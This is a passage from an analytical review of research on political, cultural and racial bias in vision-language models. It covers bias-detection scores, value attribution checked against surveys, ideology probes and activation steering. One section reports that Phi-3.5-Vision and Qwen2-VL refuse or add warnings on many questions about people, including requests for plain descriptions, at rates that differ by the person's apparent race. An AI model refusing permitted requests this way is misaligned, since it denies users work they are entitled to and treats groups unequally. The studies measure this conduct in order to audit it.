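and the researchers flag any case that scores at least 0.6. Multiplying the two parts means that uniform answers alone are not enough, and neither is disagreement with the other models.

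The method can't detect a skew that all the models share. If all six praise the same policy in every answer, the distance and the suspicion score are both zero. A skew shared by a majority can also go undetected. If a model and three of the five others always give the same kind of answer, and the other two never do, that model's distance is 0.49, below the threshold. By this formula, the researchers would flag a model that always gives the same kind of answer only if no more than about 44 percent of the other models' answers were in its cluster.

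All six models were moderately negative about government surveillance, so none of them stood out. No model reached the threshold on immigration policy or gun control either, but that shows only that the models didn't differ strongly from one another. If they all leaned left as much as GPT-4o mini does, this method wouldn't detect the lean.

The researchers flagged 142 cases, about 1.2 percent of the total, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them. LLaVA-NeXT accounted for 84. The researchers also tested the method on known cases by fine-tuning models to take a negative view of particular brands, and it detected most of them.

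### Feminism, climate and character

Two of the highlighted cases concern feminism. InternVL2's answers were pro-feminist across all prompts, and every answer from LLaVA-1.5 presented feminism as unambiguously positive. Both models scored 0.60, right at the threshold. All the models were given the same pictures, so the pictures alone can't explain why these two differed from the rest. This is some evidence of a stance in the models.

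This evidence is thin, though. The paper reports only one flagged case for InternVL2, which appears under feminism in its list of examples but under pictures of people in another table. Its counts at higher thresholds also include cases above 0.8 for InternVL2 and LLaVA-1.5, although the highest scores it lists for these models are 0.62 and 0.64.

The only score for climate change is an average across models, 0.28, just below feminism's 0.29. The score measures confidence and disagreement, not whether an answer is left-wing, so it can't show that the models take a side on climate. The climate pictures would also make a neutral answer hard to recognise. An image generator produced them from descriptions that included melting glaciers, flooded homes, a polar bear on a small ice floe and a climate protest. The researchers tried to remove pictures that showed only one side of a debate, but an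 accurate description of these scenes would still sound worried about the climate.

The evidence on people is stronger. The five topics with the highest average scores, out of 19, were all pictures of people, and they scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The researchers repeated this part with real photographs, and LLaVA-NeXT had 39 flagged cases, compared with 42 for generated faces.

Many of these cases involved judgements of character. When the models were asked about a Black person's positive qualities, LLaVA-NeXT's answer linked facial symmetry and skin tone to personal qualities, while InternVL2's included a warning that personality can't be inferred from an image. LLaVA-NeXT's answers were flagged much more often when the wording invited such judgements. The researchers flagged 34 of its 200 image-prompt pairs for the four prompts that asked for qualities, personality, impressions or inferences,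 but only 8 of 300 for the six that asked what was visible. These results show that some models readily infer character from faces, but they don't show which party the models would assign to a face, because none of the prompts asked about politics.

### Which faces get an answer

Two of the six models often refused to answer questions about people, and how often depended on the person's apparent group. The table shows refusals as a percentage of answers:

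| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Middle Eastern | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 64.7 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 49.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 50.8 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, highest of the other four | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The paper's abstract gives refusal rates that vary "from 0 to 65% across groups", but most of that range comes from differences between models. Within Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL, the largest gap between groups is about 15 points. This gap is still substantial, and the researchers report that it persisted with real photographs and with prompts that asked only for a description. But each group had only ten pictures per set, so part of the gap could come from the particular people or settings shown.

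The researchers count three kinds of response as refusals: empty answers, explicit refusals, and general warnings about judging by appearance that don't answer the question. Qwen2-VL mostly gave warnings, while Phi-3.5-Vision mostly refused explicitly. A warning is reasonable if the user asks about someone's personality, but less so if the user only wants a description. For either request, there is no obvious reason why images of Asian people should prompt a warning more often than images of Black people.

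The more recent *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different task. The researchers asked image models from OpenAI and Google to alter generated faces to look, for example, "Hispanic and gay" or "White and straight". The models refused requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those involving Black or White ones, and requests involving "gay" more often than "straight". OpenAI's model refused far more often than Google's, but it sometimes refused and sometimes complied when the researchers repeated the same request for the same picture five times. Auditors therefore need to repeat each request before treating a refusal as a fixed rule.

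Both models consistently refused to classify the person in a single photograph as gay or straight. But when the models altered pictures, a trained classifier could tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones 83 to 88 percent of the time. Similarly, a model that declines to guess a candidate's party may still associate the candidate's appearance with a party.

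## Do the values models assign across cultures match what people report?

Gallup's surveys gave a baseline for the party labels that GPT-4o mini put on Black and White candidates. Howard and colleagues also use surveys as a baseline, but on a much larger scale and for values instead of party labels. Their method, called survey grounding, checks whether a model's answers about the same person change between settings in the way surveys of real people would predict. The most striking result, about income and authority, is weaker than it looks.

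### One person, many backgrounds

The pictures come from Cultural Counterfactuals, a dataset of image sets that each show one person in several settings. According to the *Cultural counterfactuals* page from Thoughtworks, the consultancy behind the dataset, its makers used 144 descriptions combining race, age and gender to generate 7,200 portraits of people who don't exist. An image-editing model then inserted these people into real photographs of places.

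| Type of setting | Settings | Sets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Church, mosque, synagogue, Hindu temple, Buddhist temple, Shinto shrine | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Morocco, South Africa, United States | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income | Low, middle, high | 2,499 | 7,497 |

The income settings are homes from Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 63 countries with recorded incomes.

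Editing sometimes fails, for instance when the person hides the altar. The makers therefore discarded pictures that CLIP rated as too unlike the original person or place. They also erased the person from each picture, had Qwen2.5-VL-32B identify the setting, and discarded the picture if the model was wrong. This second check keeps the settings recognisable, at least to a Qwen model. It may have helped the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which later identified religion and nationality better than any other model in the main comparison (86 and 84 percent).

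### From lists of values to numbers

Howard and colleagues asked questions such as "Based on the depicted religious context, what moral values does this person hold?" They asked separately about moral, ethical and political values, wanted only a comma-separated list, and collected three answers each time. Six open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters went through the whole procedure, as did three other sizes of InternVL3, which makes 4.8 million answers in all. (Gemma 4 refused too often to be included.)

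They measured how much a model's lists change between settings with the Jaccard overlap. For two lists A and B, this is the number of values in both divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a model gives "family, hope, compassion" for a person in a poor home and "family, ambition, tradition" for the same person in a rich one, the lists share one of five distinct values, so J is 0.2 and 1 − J is 0.8. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − J over all pairs of settings.

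But most of these models generate their words partly at random, so two lists can differ even when the picture hasn't changed. Howard and colleagues measured this noise by comparing answers to the same question about the same picture.

| Model | Change when asked again about the same picture | Change between settings | First as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 0.83 | 0.84 | 99% |
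| LLaVA-v1.6 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 98% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 91% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 81% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.08 | 0.62 | 13% |

Nearly all of LLaVA's and Molmo's variation was sampling noise, although LLaVA had seemed the most sensitive to culture. Qwen2.5-VL looks much better here partly because the researchers set its temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, close to zero. At that setting, it gives nearly the same answer each time. Qwen3.6 ran at 0.7 and the other four models at 1. Because of these differences, the check is sound for each model individually but doesn't rank the models fairly.

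The question's wording also adds to the differences. When Howard and colleagues removed "Based on the depicted religious context" from it, Qwen2.5-VL's sensitivity for ethical values fell from 0.60 to 0.23. A user who doesn't mention religion would probably see much less variation than the main results suggest.

To compare the lists with surveys, Howard and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign every value to one of six moral foundations or to none. A foundation's share of an answer r is

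share(f, r) = number of values in r assigned to f / number of values in r

and its score for a setting is the average share over all the answers. A noisy model can still have a clear average tendency, because each income level has 7,497 answers for each type of value.

Sorting single words into moral foundations is hard. Three of the paper's authors labelled 50 values without seeing GPT-5.4's labels, and they agreed with GPT-5.4 (a kappa of 0.42 to 0.63) about as much as they agreed with one another. A jury of three other language models agreed with GPT-5.4 more often overall, but rejected about a third of its "authority" labels.

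### Why only three foundations were left

One of the two surveys, the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2), measures the foundations directly. Its data cover 5,312 people in 22 countries. The other is the World Values Survey, which *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a widely used international survey with waves since the 1980s. Its seventh wave has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries, but it wasn't designed around moral foundations. Howard and colleagues had the jury of language models assign each of 239 survey questions to a foundation if possible. At least two of the three models agreed on a foundation for 88 questions.

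Howard and colleagues then tested whether these questions measure the foundations they were assigned to. In the 15 countries that both surveys cover, they correlated each foundation's average score in one survey with its score in the other. The correlation was 0.89 for authority, 0.86 for loyalty and 0.85 for sanctity. It was −0.04 for proportionality and −0.18 for equality, the two parts into which the MFQ-2 splits fairness, and −0.52 for care. The questions assigned to care include one on whether the environment should come before economic growth, and countries that score high on such questions tend to score low on care in the MFQ-2. They dropped these foundations because a mismatch could have come from the survey questions as easily as from the model.

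Leaving out care and fairness was the right decision, but liberals stress these concerns most, and without them the study can't show whether models assign too much of either to anyone. The validation also covers only differences between countries. Questions that correctly rank Morocco above the United States can still be a poor measure of how rich and poor people differ.

### Rankings instead of amounts

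A model's shares and a survey's answer scales are in different units, so Howard and colleagues compare only the order of the settings. They use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If d is the difference between a setting's rank in the model's answers and its rank in the survey, and n is the number of settings, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives averages over the three foundations and the three types of value.

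| Comparison | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.6 | Molmo | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality, MFQ-2 | −0.07 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nationality, World Values Survey | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Religion, World Values Survey | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Income, World Values Survey | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

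Most of these correlations are weak, and no model is best in more than one row. Qwen3.6 matches the MFQ-2 well on nationality but hardly matches the World Values Survey, partly because the two comparisons share only three countries: India, Morocco and the United States. The surveys' results also conflict. Morocco scores higher than India on sanctity, loyalty and authority in the MFQ-2 but lower on all three in the World Values Survey, so no model could match both.

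On nationality, LLaVA matches the World Values Survey best, yet it picked the correct country from a list for only 23 percent of the pictures. Its average authority share ranges only from 10 to 12 percent across the eight countries. Ranking ignores how small these differences are, so a high ρ doesn't mean that a model represents in detail how countries differ.

### Income and authority

For income, the models matched people's reports fairly well on two foundations. Averaged over the types of value, ρ was between 0.33 and 0.83 for sanctity and between 0.50 and 1.00 for loyalty. For authority, it was negative in all six models. Howard and colleagues describe this as an inversion in which lower-income people endorse authority more than higher-income people do, but the models assign more authority values to people in richer homes.

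With three income levels, the formula reduces to ρ = 1 − Σd²/4, and Σd² can only be 0, 2, 6 or 8. The correlation for one type of value is therefore always 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, unless there is a tie. The published numbers are averages of three such values, and together with the published share of correctly ordered pairs, they mostly reveal which three:

| Model | Average ρ | Values behind it | 95% interval |
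|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | −0.83 | −1, −1, −0.5 | −1.0 to −0.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | −0.83 | −1, −1, −0.5 | −1.0 to −0.3 |
| InternVL3 | −0.67 | −1, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.50 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.50 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.3 |
| Molmo | −0.33 | −1, −0.5, 0.5 or −1, −1, 1 | −1.0 to 0.3 |

The −0.83 figure means that two orders were exactly reversed and one was partly reversed, so it is less precise than it looks. The intervals exclude zero for only two of the six models, and even these intervals are rough. Howard and colleagues computed them by repeatedly drawing three income levels at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the correlation, but only 6 of the 27 possible draws contain all three levels.

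All six models being negative is better evidence than any one of them, but the models aren't six independent tests. They saw the same pictures and probably learned from similar data, and each was compared with the same survey order. That order is itself doubtful:

| Authority | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11% | 22% | 22% |
| InternVL3 | 12% | 17% | 16% |
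| Gemma 3 | 16% | 19% | 18% |
| LLaVA | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Molmo | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| Survey score (higher = more authority) | −0.65 | −0.68 | −0.65 |

The poorest and richest respondents have the same score to two decimals, and the middle group's score is 0.03 lower. Country scores range from −1.31 in Germany to −0.41 in China, a gap 30 times as large. Whether a model counts as "inverted" therefore depends partly on a difference between rich and poor that is too small to show at two decimals. A model that assigns the most authority to rich homes and the least to poor ones has a ρ of −0.5, but it would have a ρ of +0.5 if the survey's rich and poor groups swapped ranks.

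The claim that models reverse the survey pattern is therefore too strong. In this survey, authority hardly varies with income, yet Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Gemma 3 assign clearly less of it to people in poor homes. LLaVA and Molmo barely distinguish between the income levels at all. (The published breakdown omits Qwen3.6.)

However, the survey may understate the real relationship for pictures like these. Respondents place their household on an income scale for their own country, so a low-income German counts as poor, while Dollar Street compares homes across the world. Authority scores are higher in India and Morocco than in Germany or the United States, so a survey comparison based on absolute income might more clearly show the pattern that Howard and colleagues describe.

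"Authority" may also mean different things in the models' answers and in the survey. In one example, Gemma 3 assigned "responsibility", "tradition", "respect" and "discretion" to a young White man in a high-income home, and all four counted as authority. The survey questions cover obedience and confidence in the police, but also army rule and leaders who ignore parliament, and someone can value discretion without wanting the army to govern.

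Howard and colleagues checked whether the correlation stayed negative under other conditions. It did in 33 of 36 combinations of model and race, and in all combinations of model with gender or age. It also stayed negative for every model when they removed the reference to the setting from the question. Replacing GPT-5.4's labels with the jury's didn't change the sign either. These results make it unlikely that one group of faces or one judge produced the negative correlation. But all the checks use the same survey scores, so they can't resolve the problem that those scores are nearly tied.

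The exact correlations are also unstable. Two of the additional experiments repeated the original prompts on samples of 500 sets. LLaVA's correlation was −0.67 in one and −0.17 in the other, compared with −0.83 on the full dataset.

An analysis that doesn't depend on the survey supports the idea that models stereotype by income. Howard and colleagues matched the values to a dictionary of words for warmth and competence. For Qwen3.6's ethical values, the share of warmth words fell from 71 percent in low-income settings to 43 percent in high-income ones, while the share of competence words rose from 24 to 31 percent.

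### Without the picture, and with bigger models

To test whether the models get these associations from the pictures or from what they learned about words, Howard and colleagues replaced the images with descriptions of the setting in the prompt, such as a picture of a person in a Christian church. Agreement with the surveys mostly got worse for religion and income. Qwen2.5-VL's average correlation for religion, for example, fell from 0.41 to 0.04. For nationality, several models matched the MFQ-2 better without the picture, perhaps because a country's name is a clearer cue than a street scene.

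The correlation between income and authority moved towards zero:

| Model | With the image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| LLaVA | −0.83 | −0.33 |
| Gemma 3 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
| Molmo | −0.33 | 0.46 |
| Average | −0.54 | −0.18 |

Howard and colleagues conclude that the pattern is mainly an association learned from text and that the image amplifies it. They argue that a flaw in the images can't be the cause, since the pattern persists without images.

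The text-only experiment is too small to support either conclusion. It has 918 answers in total, which is what six models would produce by answering 51 prompts three times each. A model's ranking of the income levels for one type of value then rests on three answers per level, instead of 7,497. If the models had ordered the levels at random, the average of the twelve correlations behind the −0.18 would have a standard error of about

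√(0.5 / 12) ≈ 0.20

because a rank correlation over three items has a variance of 0.5 when the order is random. An average of −0.18 is therefore compatible with no association at all. Molmo's 0.46 isn't an average of three values from the list above, which suggests that two income levels had exactly the same share, as can easily happen with so few answers. More text-only answers would be cheap to collect and could settle the matter.

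Larger models didn't do better. Across four sizes of InternVL3, the correlation between income and authority was −1.00 at 1 billion parameters, −0.67 at 8 billion, −0.50 at 14 billion and −0.67 at 38 billion. Agreement with the surveys on religion and nationality showed no clear trend either. The negative correlation between income and authority was stronger in Qwen3.6 than in the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL. The study did not test the largest commercial models, which might do better.

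### People depicted as Middle Eastern

The other two patterns concern the race of the person in the picture. Howard and colleagues measure these with pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of settings that the model ranks in the same order as the survey. Random guessing would give about 0.50. The table compares people depicted as Middle Eastern with the range for the five other groups (Black, East Asian, Latino, South Asian and White).

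| Model | Income: Middle Eastern | Income: other groups | US setting: Middle Eastern | US setting: other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0.11 | 0.48–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.92–0.97 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.19 | 0.52–0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81–0.94 |
| InternVL3 | 0.33 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36–0.78 |
| LLaVA | 0.37 | 0.44–0.70 | 0.72 | 0.50–0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.56 | 0.59–0.78 | 0.56 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Molmo | 0.70 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.56 | 0.72–0.86 |

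In the income settings, four models scored below chance for Middle Eastern people. Poor image editing doesn't seem to be the reason, since Middle Eastern people in the edited images resembled their original portraits slightly more closely than any other group did.

The survey also has near-ties here. The low- and high-income groups are nearly tied on authority, and the low- and middle-income groups are nearly tied on loyalty, so the order of the groups is close to arbitrary in two of the nine comparisons behind each score. Reversing both could raise a score by up to 0.22. That could bring InternVL3 and LLaVA up to chance, but Qwen3.6 and Gemma 3 would still be below it.

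Howard and colleagues suggest that the models assign faith, family and deference to Middle Eastern people whatever their income. That would explain why the models don't agree with the survey, but not why agreement is far below chance, which requires a fairly consistent reversed order. The result also depends on how the judge classifies ambiguous values. When the researchers kept only the values that all three jury models classified the same way, the gap between Middle Eastern people and the other groups shrank from 0.45 to 0.02 for Qwen3.6 and from 0.47 to 0.13 for Gemma 3. They note that this left only about 21 percent of the values, which adds noise.

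The third pattern is that Qwen3.6, Gemma 3 and Molmo place the United States less accurately relative to the other four countries in the MFQ-2 comparison when the person in the American setting looks Middle Eastern. For example, in an American setting, Gemma 3 named "ambition", "patriotism" and "adventure" for a White man, "ambition", "independence" and "progress" for a Black man, and "hospitality", "honor", "modesty" and "piety" for a Middle Eastern man.

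These lists are good evidence that the face changes the answer, because the setting is the same. The survey comparison adds less than it seems to, because the MFQ-2 figures Howard and colleagues use are averages for all Americans. If Middle Eastern Americans report different values from other Americans, a model that accounted for this would score lower. The pattern also depends on the prompt. Without the words about national context, the average gap across the five countries fell from 0.17 to 0.05 for Qwen3.6 and from 0.09 to 0.01 for Gemma 3, and it reversed for Molmo.

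### Self-description and outside judgement

Surveys record what people say about their own values, while the models assign values to strangers in images. People may claim values they don't live by, and people in different countries may use the same answer scale differently. A mismatch could therefore arise because people describe themselves differently from how others see them, even if the model's impression is reasonable.

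Howard and colleagues reply that value attribution always involves an outside judgement, and that they know of no better standard than what people from the same culture report about themselves. Asking other people to judge the pictures would introduce those people's prejudices. This is a good answer on whether the models are accurate, but a less satisfying one on whether they stereotype more than people do, because nobody showed the pictures to human viewers. People might also assign more authority to the owner of an expensive home.

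They also tested the objection by telling the models to imagine being the person in the image and state their own values. The correlation between income and authority stayed negative in five of the six models but rose from −0.50 to 0.33 in Gemma 3. All six still matched the income rankings less well for Middle Eastern people than for others, though Qwen3.6's gap fell from 0.47 to 0.10. The patterns therefore don't depend entirely on third-person wording. The answers still aren't self-reports, because a model playing a poor woman in Morocco is guessing what such a woman would say.

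### Choosing between pictures

*ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) avoids judging individuals by giving the model a country and a question from the World Values Survey. The model chooses between two pictures that represent opposite answers, and its choice is correct if it matches the answer closer to the country's average. *Beyond Words* (Yadav, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses images to indicate the culture itself.

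To make each pair of images, Wang and colleagues had one model plan a scene, an image generator draw a neutral version, and another model edit it in two directions. Reviewers rejected pairs that differed in irrelevant ways or gave the answer away with text or flags. This left 224 of 290 questions, which the researchers used to test six models on 13 countries.

The models chose correctly 72.8 percent of the time when the answers were in words and 62.6 percent when they were pictures. Gemini 3 Flash did best with pictures, at 70.2 percent, followed by GPT-5.4-mini at 66.6 percent. Misreading the pictures doesn't fully explain the drop, because accuracy remained lower even when a model could tell which answer each picture showed.

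These models are newer than most that Howard and colleagues tested, and the task has a clearer correct answer. But a score above 50 percent doesn't prove knowledge of a particular country. On questions where all 13 countries lean the same way, a model can answer correctly without using the country's name.

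## How is ideology represented inside a vision-language model?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers. Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. These could show whether a vision-language model uses one internal liberal–conservative scale for both words and pictures. If it does, political associations learned from text could affect how the model processes photographs, even when nobody asks about politics.

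### From neurons to a direction

Some neurons in a network respond to the same subject in words and pictures. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported one in CLIP that responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to his vice president, Mike Pence. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*, Schwettmann (2023) found similar neurons in language models originally trained without images. Although the Trump neuron responds to two political allies, it does not measure where someone falls on a left-right scale.

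To look for an ideological scale, researchers use a linear probe, a regression that estimates a property from a model's activations. The probe multiplies each activation in a vector x by a weight and adds the results to get a single score, θ·x, where θ is the vector of weights. θ is called a direction because the score rises as the activations move along it.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, did this for text. They asked three language models for a statement by each of 552 politicians, the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president, and recorded the activations just before the models began the statement. They fitted a separate probe to each attention head, a component that draws information from earlier words. Llama-2, for example, has 1,024 of them. The method, ridge regression, chooses the θ that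 minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

where yᵢ is politician i's DW-NOMINATE score. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with about 128 weights could easily overfit a few hundred politicians.

For politicians held out of training, scores from the best attention head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with their actual DW-NOMINATE scores. With randomly shuffled DW-NOMINATE scores, the correlation was about 0.15. The same probes worked on 400 American news outlets, where their scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' slant. They worked less well on 411 parties outside the United States, where Llama-2's correlation was 0.53 overall, above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand but negative in some countries.

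These prompts contain little besides a name, so the probe may be detecting what the model has learned about the politician. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking three models to reverse the letters of each name, a task unrelated to politics. The best heads still reached correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. Much of the signal therefore comes from recognising the politician.

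Probes can also detect party in politicians' own words. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained one on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. At one layer of Llama 3.1, the probe scored a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5 percent of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly 64.4 percent of the time. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, but if the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, a cutoff would classify well over 80 percent of the tweets correctly. A model's activations can therefore contain more political information than its answers reveal.

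One direction may not capture all of a model's representation of ideology. The difference between the two parties' average activations separated the tweets much less well than the trained probe (71.5 percent), which Tam takes as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions. This is weak evidence, because a probe can also do better by discounting unrelated variation, such as differences in topic. It is more suggestive that after Tam removed the partisan direction, Llama still continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care", a conservative framing. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, likewise warn that a single political axis can confound different concepts.

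### Scoring pictures with a probe trained on names

The evidence that pictures activate the same direction comes largely from one master's thesis at the University of Chicago, Zhang (2026), *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*. (An earlier conference paper by Zhang covers the text experiments.)

Zhang follows Kim and colleagues in fitting probes to the names of members of Congress, then selects the K heads that predict DW-NOMINATE best. Next, Qwen3-VL gets a picture and a request to describe its contents in one sentence. The resulting image tokens pass through the same attention heads as words do. The score of token j is

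m(j) = (1/K) Σₕ θₕ · xₕ(j)

where the sum runs over the K selected heads and xₕ(j) is the activation of head h at that token. Averaging m(j) over all the image tokens gives the picture's score, with higher numbers meaning more conservative. Since Zhang fitted θ without any pictures, a correlation between these scores and politicians' ideology would suggest that words and pictures share a direction.

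Zhang found such a correlation in two collections. The picture scores for 550 official portraits of members of Congress correlated with DW-NOMINATE at r = 0.54, accounting for about 29 percent of the variation in ideology. For 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, each member's average score correlated with DW-NOMINATE at r = 0.58, accounting for about 34 percent.

Zhang then scored 25,000 ordinary photographs from Unsplash, a stock-photo site. Dense cities, diverse crowds, Pride symbols and public transport scored as liberal, while open countryside, cattle, cowboys and gas stations scored as conservative. The model's ability to recognise politicians can't easily explain this pattern. But the photographs have no correct political labels, and viewers can often find a theme in the highest-scoring pictures on any scale. Zhang calls the patterns qualitative and "hypothesis-generating".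 Two checks would help. People could describe the most extreme pictures without knowing which end of the scale they came from, and the whole process could be repeated with probes trained on shuffled scores.

### Ideology, party or a familiar face?

The probe was trained on the names of members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and the portraits show members of the same Congress. If Qwen3-VL recognises a face, it may activate whatever it associates with that person's name, and the probe would then be picking up the same associations it was trained on. The difference between the average Republican and Democratic heatmaps was largest near eye level, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

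Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise some members, but argues that the result is still informative because faces and names fall on the same axis. That is true, but the result would then reflect what the model has learned about politicians, and wouldn't show that it can detect ideology in an unfamiliar picture.

It isn't known how many members Qwen3-VL recognises, and models differ in this ability. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B identified Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures of each, but the footballer Lionel Messi in none. Researchers could ask Qwen3-VL to name the person in every portrait and calculate the correlation separately for those it can't name. Portraits of losing candidates who never became well known would be an even better test. If the correlation disappeared for unfamiliar faces, recognition would be its likely cause.

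If it survived, the model might still be responding to race or gender. Based on the figures given earlier for the Congress elected in 2024, a score that recorded only whether a House member belonged to a racial or ethnic minority would correlate with party at about 0.44. A score that recorded only gender would correlate at about 0.29 across both chambers. These numbers are only a rough guide because the portraits come from an earlier Congress, but they are large compared with 0.54. Xi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only white men.

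Party alone could also produce the correlations, as the earlier classifiers of politicians' photographs showed. Suppose that the picture scores carry no information about ideology within either party, and that the parties' average picture scores are d standard deviations apart. If the parties are equally large and every member has the party's average DW-NOMINATE score, then

r = d / √(d² + 4)

A gap of about 1.3 standard deviations between the two parties' average scores gives r = 0.54. If the scores are normally distributed, that gap would identify the correct party for about 74 percent of the portraits, so a moderately good party detector could match Zhang's result.

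Correlations within each party would separate these possibilities, but Zhang reports none. If Qwen3-VL's scores tracked DW-NOMINATE among Republicans and among Democrats, the case for ideology would be much stronger, although recognition could produce that result too. Studies of text do report within-party correlations, including *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) and *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (2023).

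Another problem is that the Twitter images include graphics and memes. A vision-language model can read a slogan in a picture, and a probe trained on text may respond to those words. Zhang could hide the text and score the images again to find out how much the rest of the picture contributes. The correlation of 0.58 also applies to members' averages, not to individual pictures.

Some of the signal could still come from visible objects. *Perceive, Refine, Reason* found American flags in 42.7 percent of Republican legislators' Facebook images and 34.6 percent of Democrats'. The paper describes the link between flags and ideology as gradual, not just a difference between the parties. But it fits its lines to data from both parties together, so party differences alone could make them slope upwards.

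### What happens when the direction is shifted

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model is writing:

x′ = x + α σ θ

Here σ is the usual spread of that head's activations, and α sets how strongly the method shifts them. Kim and colleagues used this method to make essays sound more liberal (negative α) or more conservative (positive α).

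Zhang used this method to test political judgement in text models. GPT-4o mini wrote 240 statements on six issues in the names of 40 politicians, and the models judged whether each was biased towards the liberal or the conservative side. When Zhang pushed Llama-2 to the left, it labelled most of the statements conservative. After a push to the right, it labelled many of the same statements liberal. The push seems to have moved what Llama-2 treated as the political centre.

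This did not hold for every model. The table shows the correlation between α and the average label. According to Zhang, a negative correlation means that pushing to the left produced more "conservative" labels.

| Model | 8 heads changed | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
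| Qwen-2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

(The thesis scores "liberal" as 2 and "conservative" as −2, which would reverse this reading. The description of Llama-2's answers suggests that the table uses the opposite coding.)

Zhang suggests that Llama-3.1's later training merged its own ideology with its perception of bias. But this doesn't explain why the correlation's sign also changes with the number of heads within Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5. The correlations are based on at most seven values of α, so they provide little information about the size of the effect. In a separate test, models told to answer as a liberal kept choosing Joe Biden over Donald Trump, however strongly Zhang steered them. The direction can therefore affect a model's judgements, but steering along it doesn't move the model left or right in every task.

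### Steering a picture

Janus-Pro uses the same language model to generate both text and images as sequences of tokens. Zhang added the text-derived direction while the model was generating pictures from the prompt "A politician". The composition stayed roughly the same, but steering the model left made faces softer and more relaxed, while steering it right made postures stiffer and expressions sterner.

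The prompt "Hillary Clinton" led to bigger changes. When the model was pushed left, the images showed her under bright spotlights, in a crowd, wearing a high-collared Zhongshan suit, a style associated with Mao-era China. When it was pushed right, the images were darker and showed her in a black leather jacket. Neither outfit has much to do with how American legislators vote, so the direction seems to include broader associations with left and right.

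These are examples, and there are no counts of how often each change appeared. For Clinton, α was 100 in each direction. Kim and colleagues found that most of their models' text became incoherent when α went beyond 30. The two scales may not be comparable, but a push of 100 could distort a picture in ways unrelated to politics. Pushes of the same size in random directions would show which changes are specific to ideology.

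*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that, in models that generate both text and images, directions learned from text can steer images and directions learned from images can steer text. Earlier work had found that the transfer from images to text was much weaker. The 2026 results make it plausible that a text direction can steer images, but they don't show that Zhang's direction represents ideology.

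### How image generators depict values

*Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of what image generators draw when a prompt names a value. The researchers used Schwartz's theory of values to write 140 prompts, such as "a successful person" and "an unsuccessful person". They generated 50 images per prompt with each of four models, for a total of 28,000. Another model described the images, and the researchers grouped similar descriptions into 121 types of scene.

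To measure variety, they used the effective number of scene types,

N = 1 / Σ p(c)²

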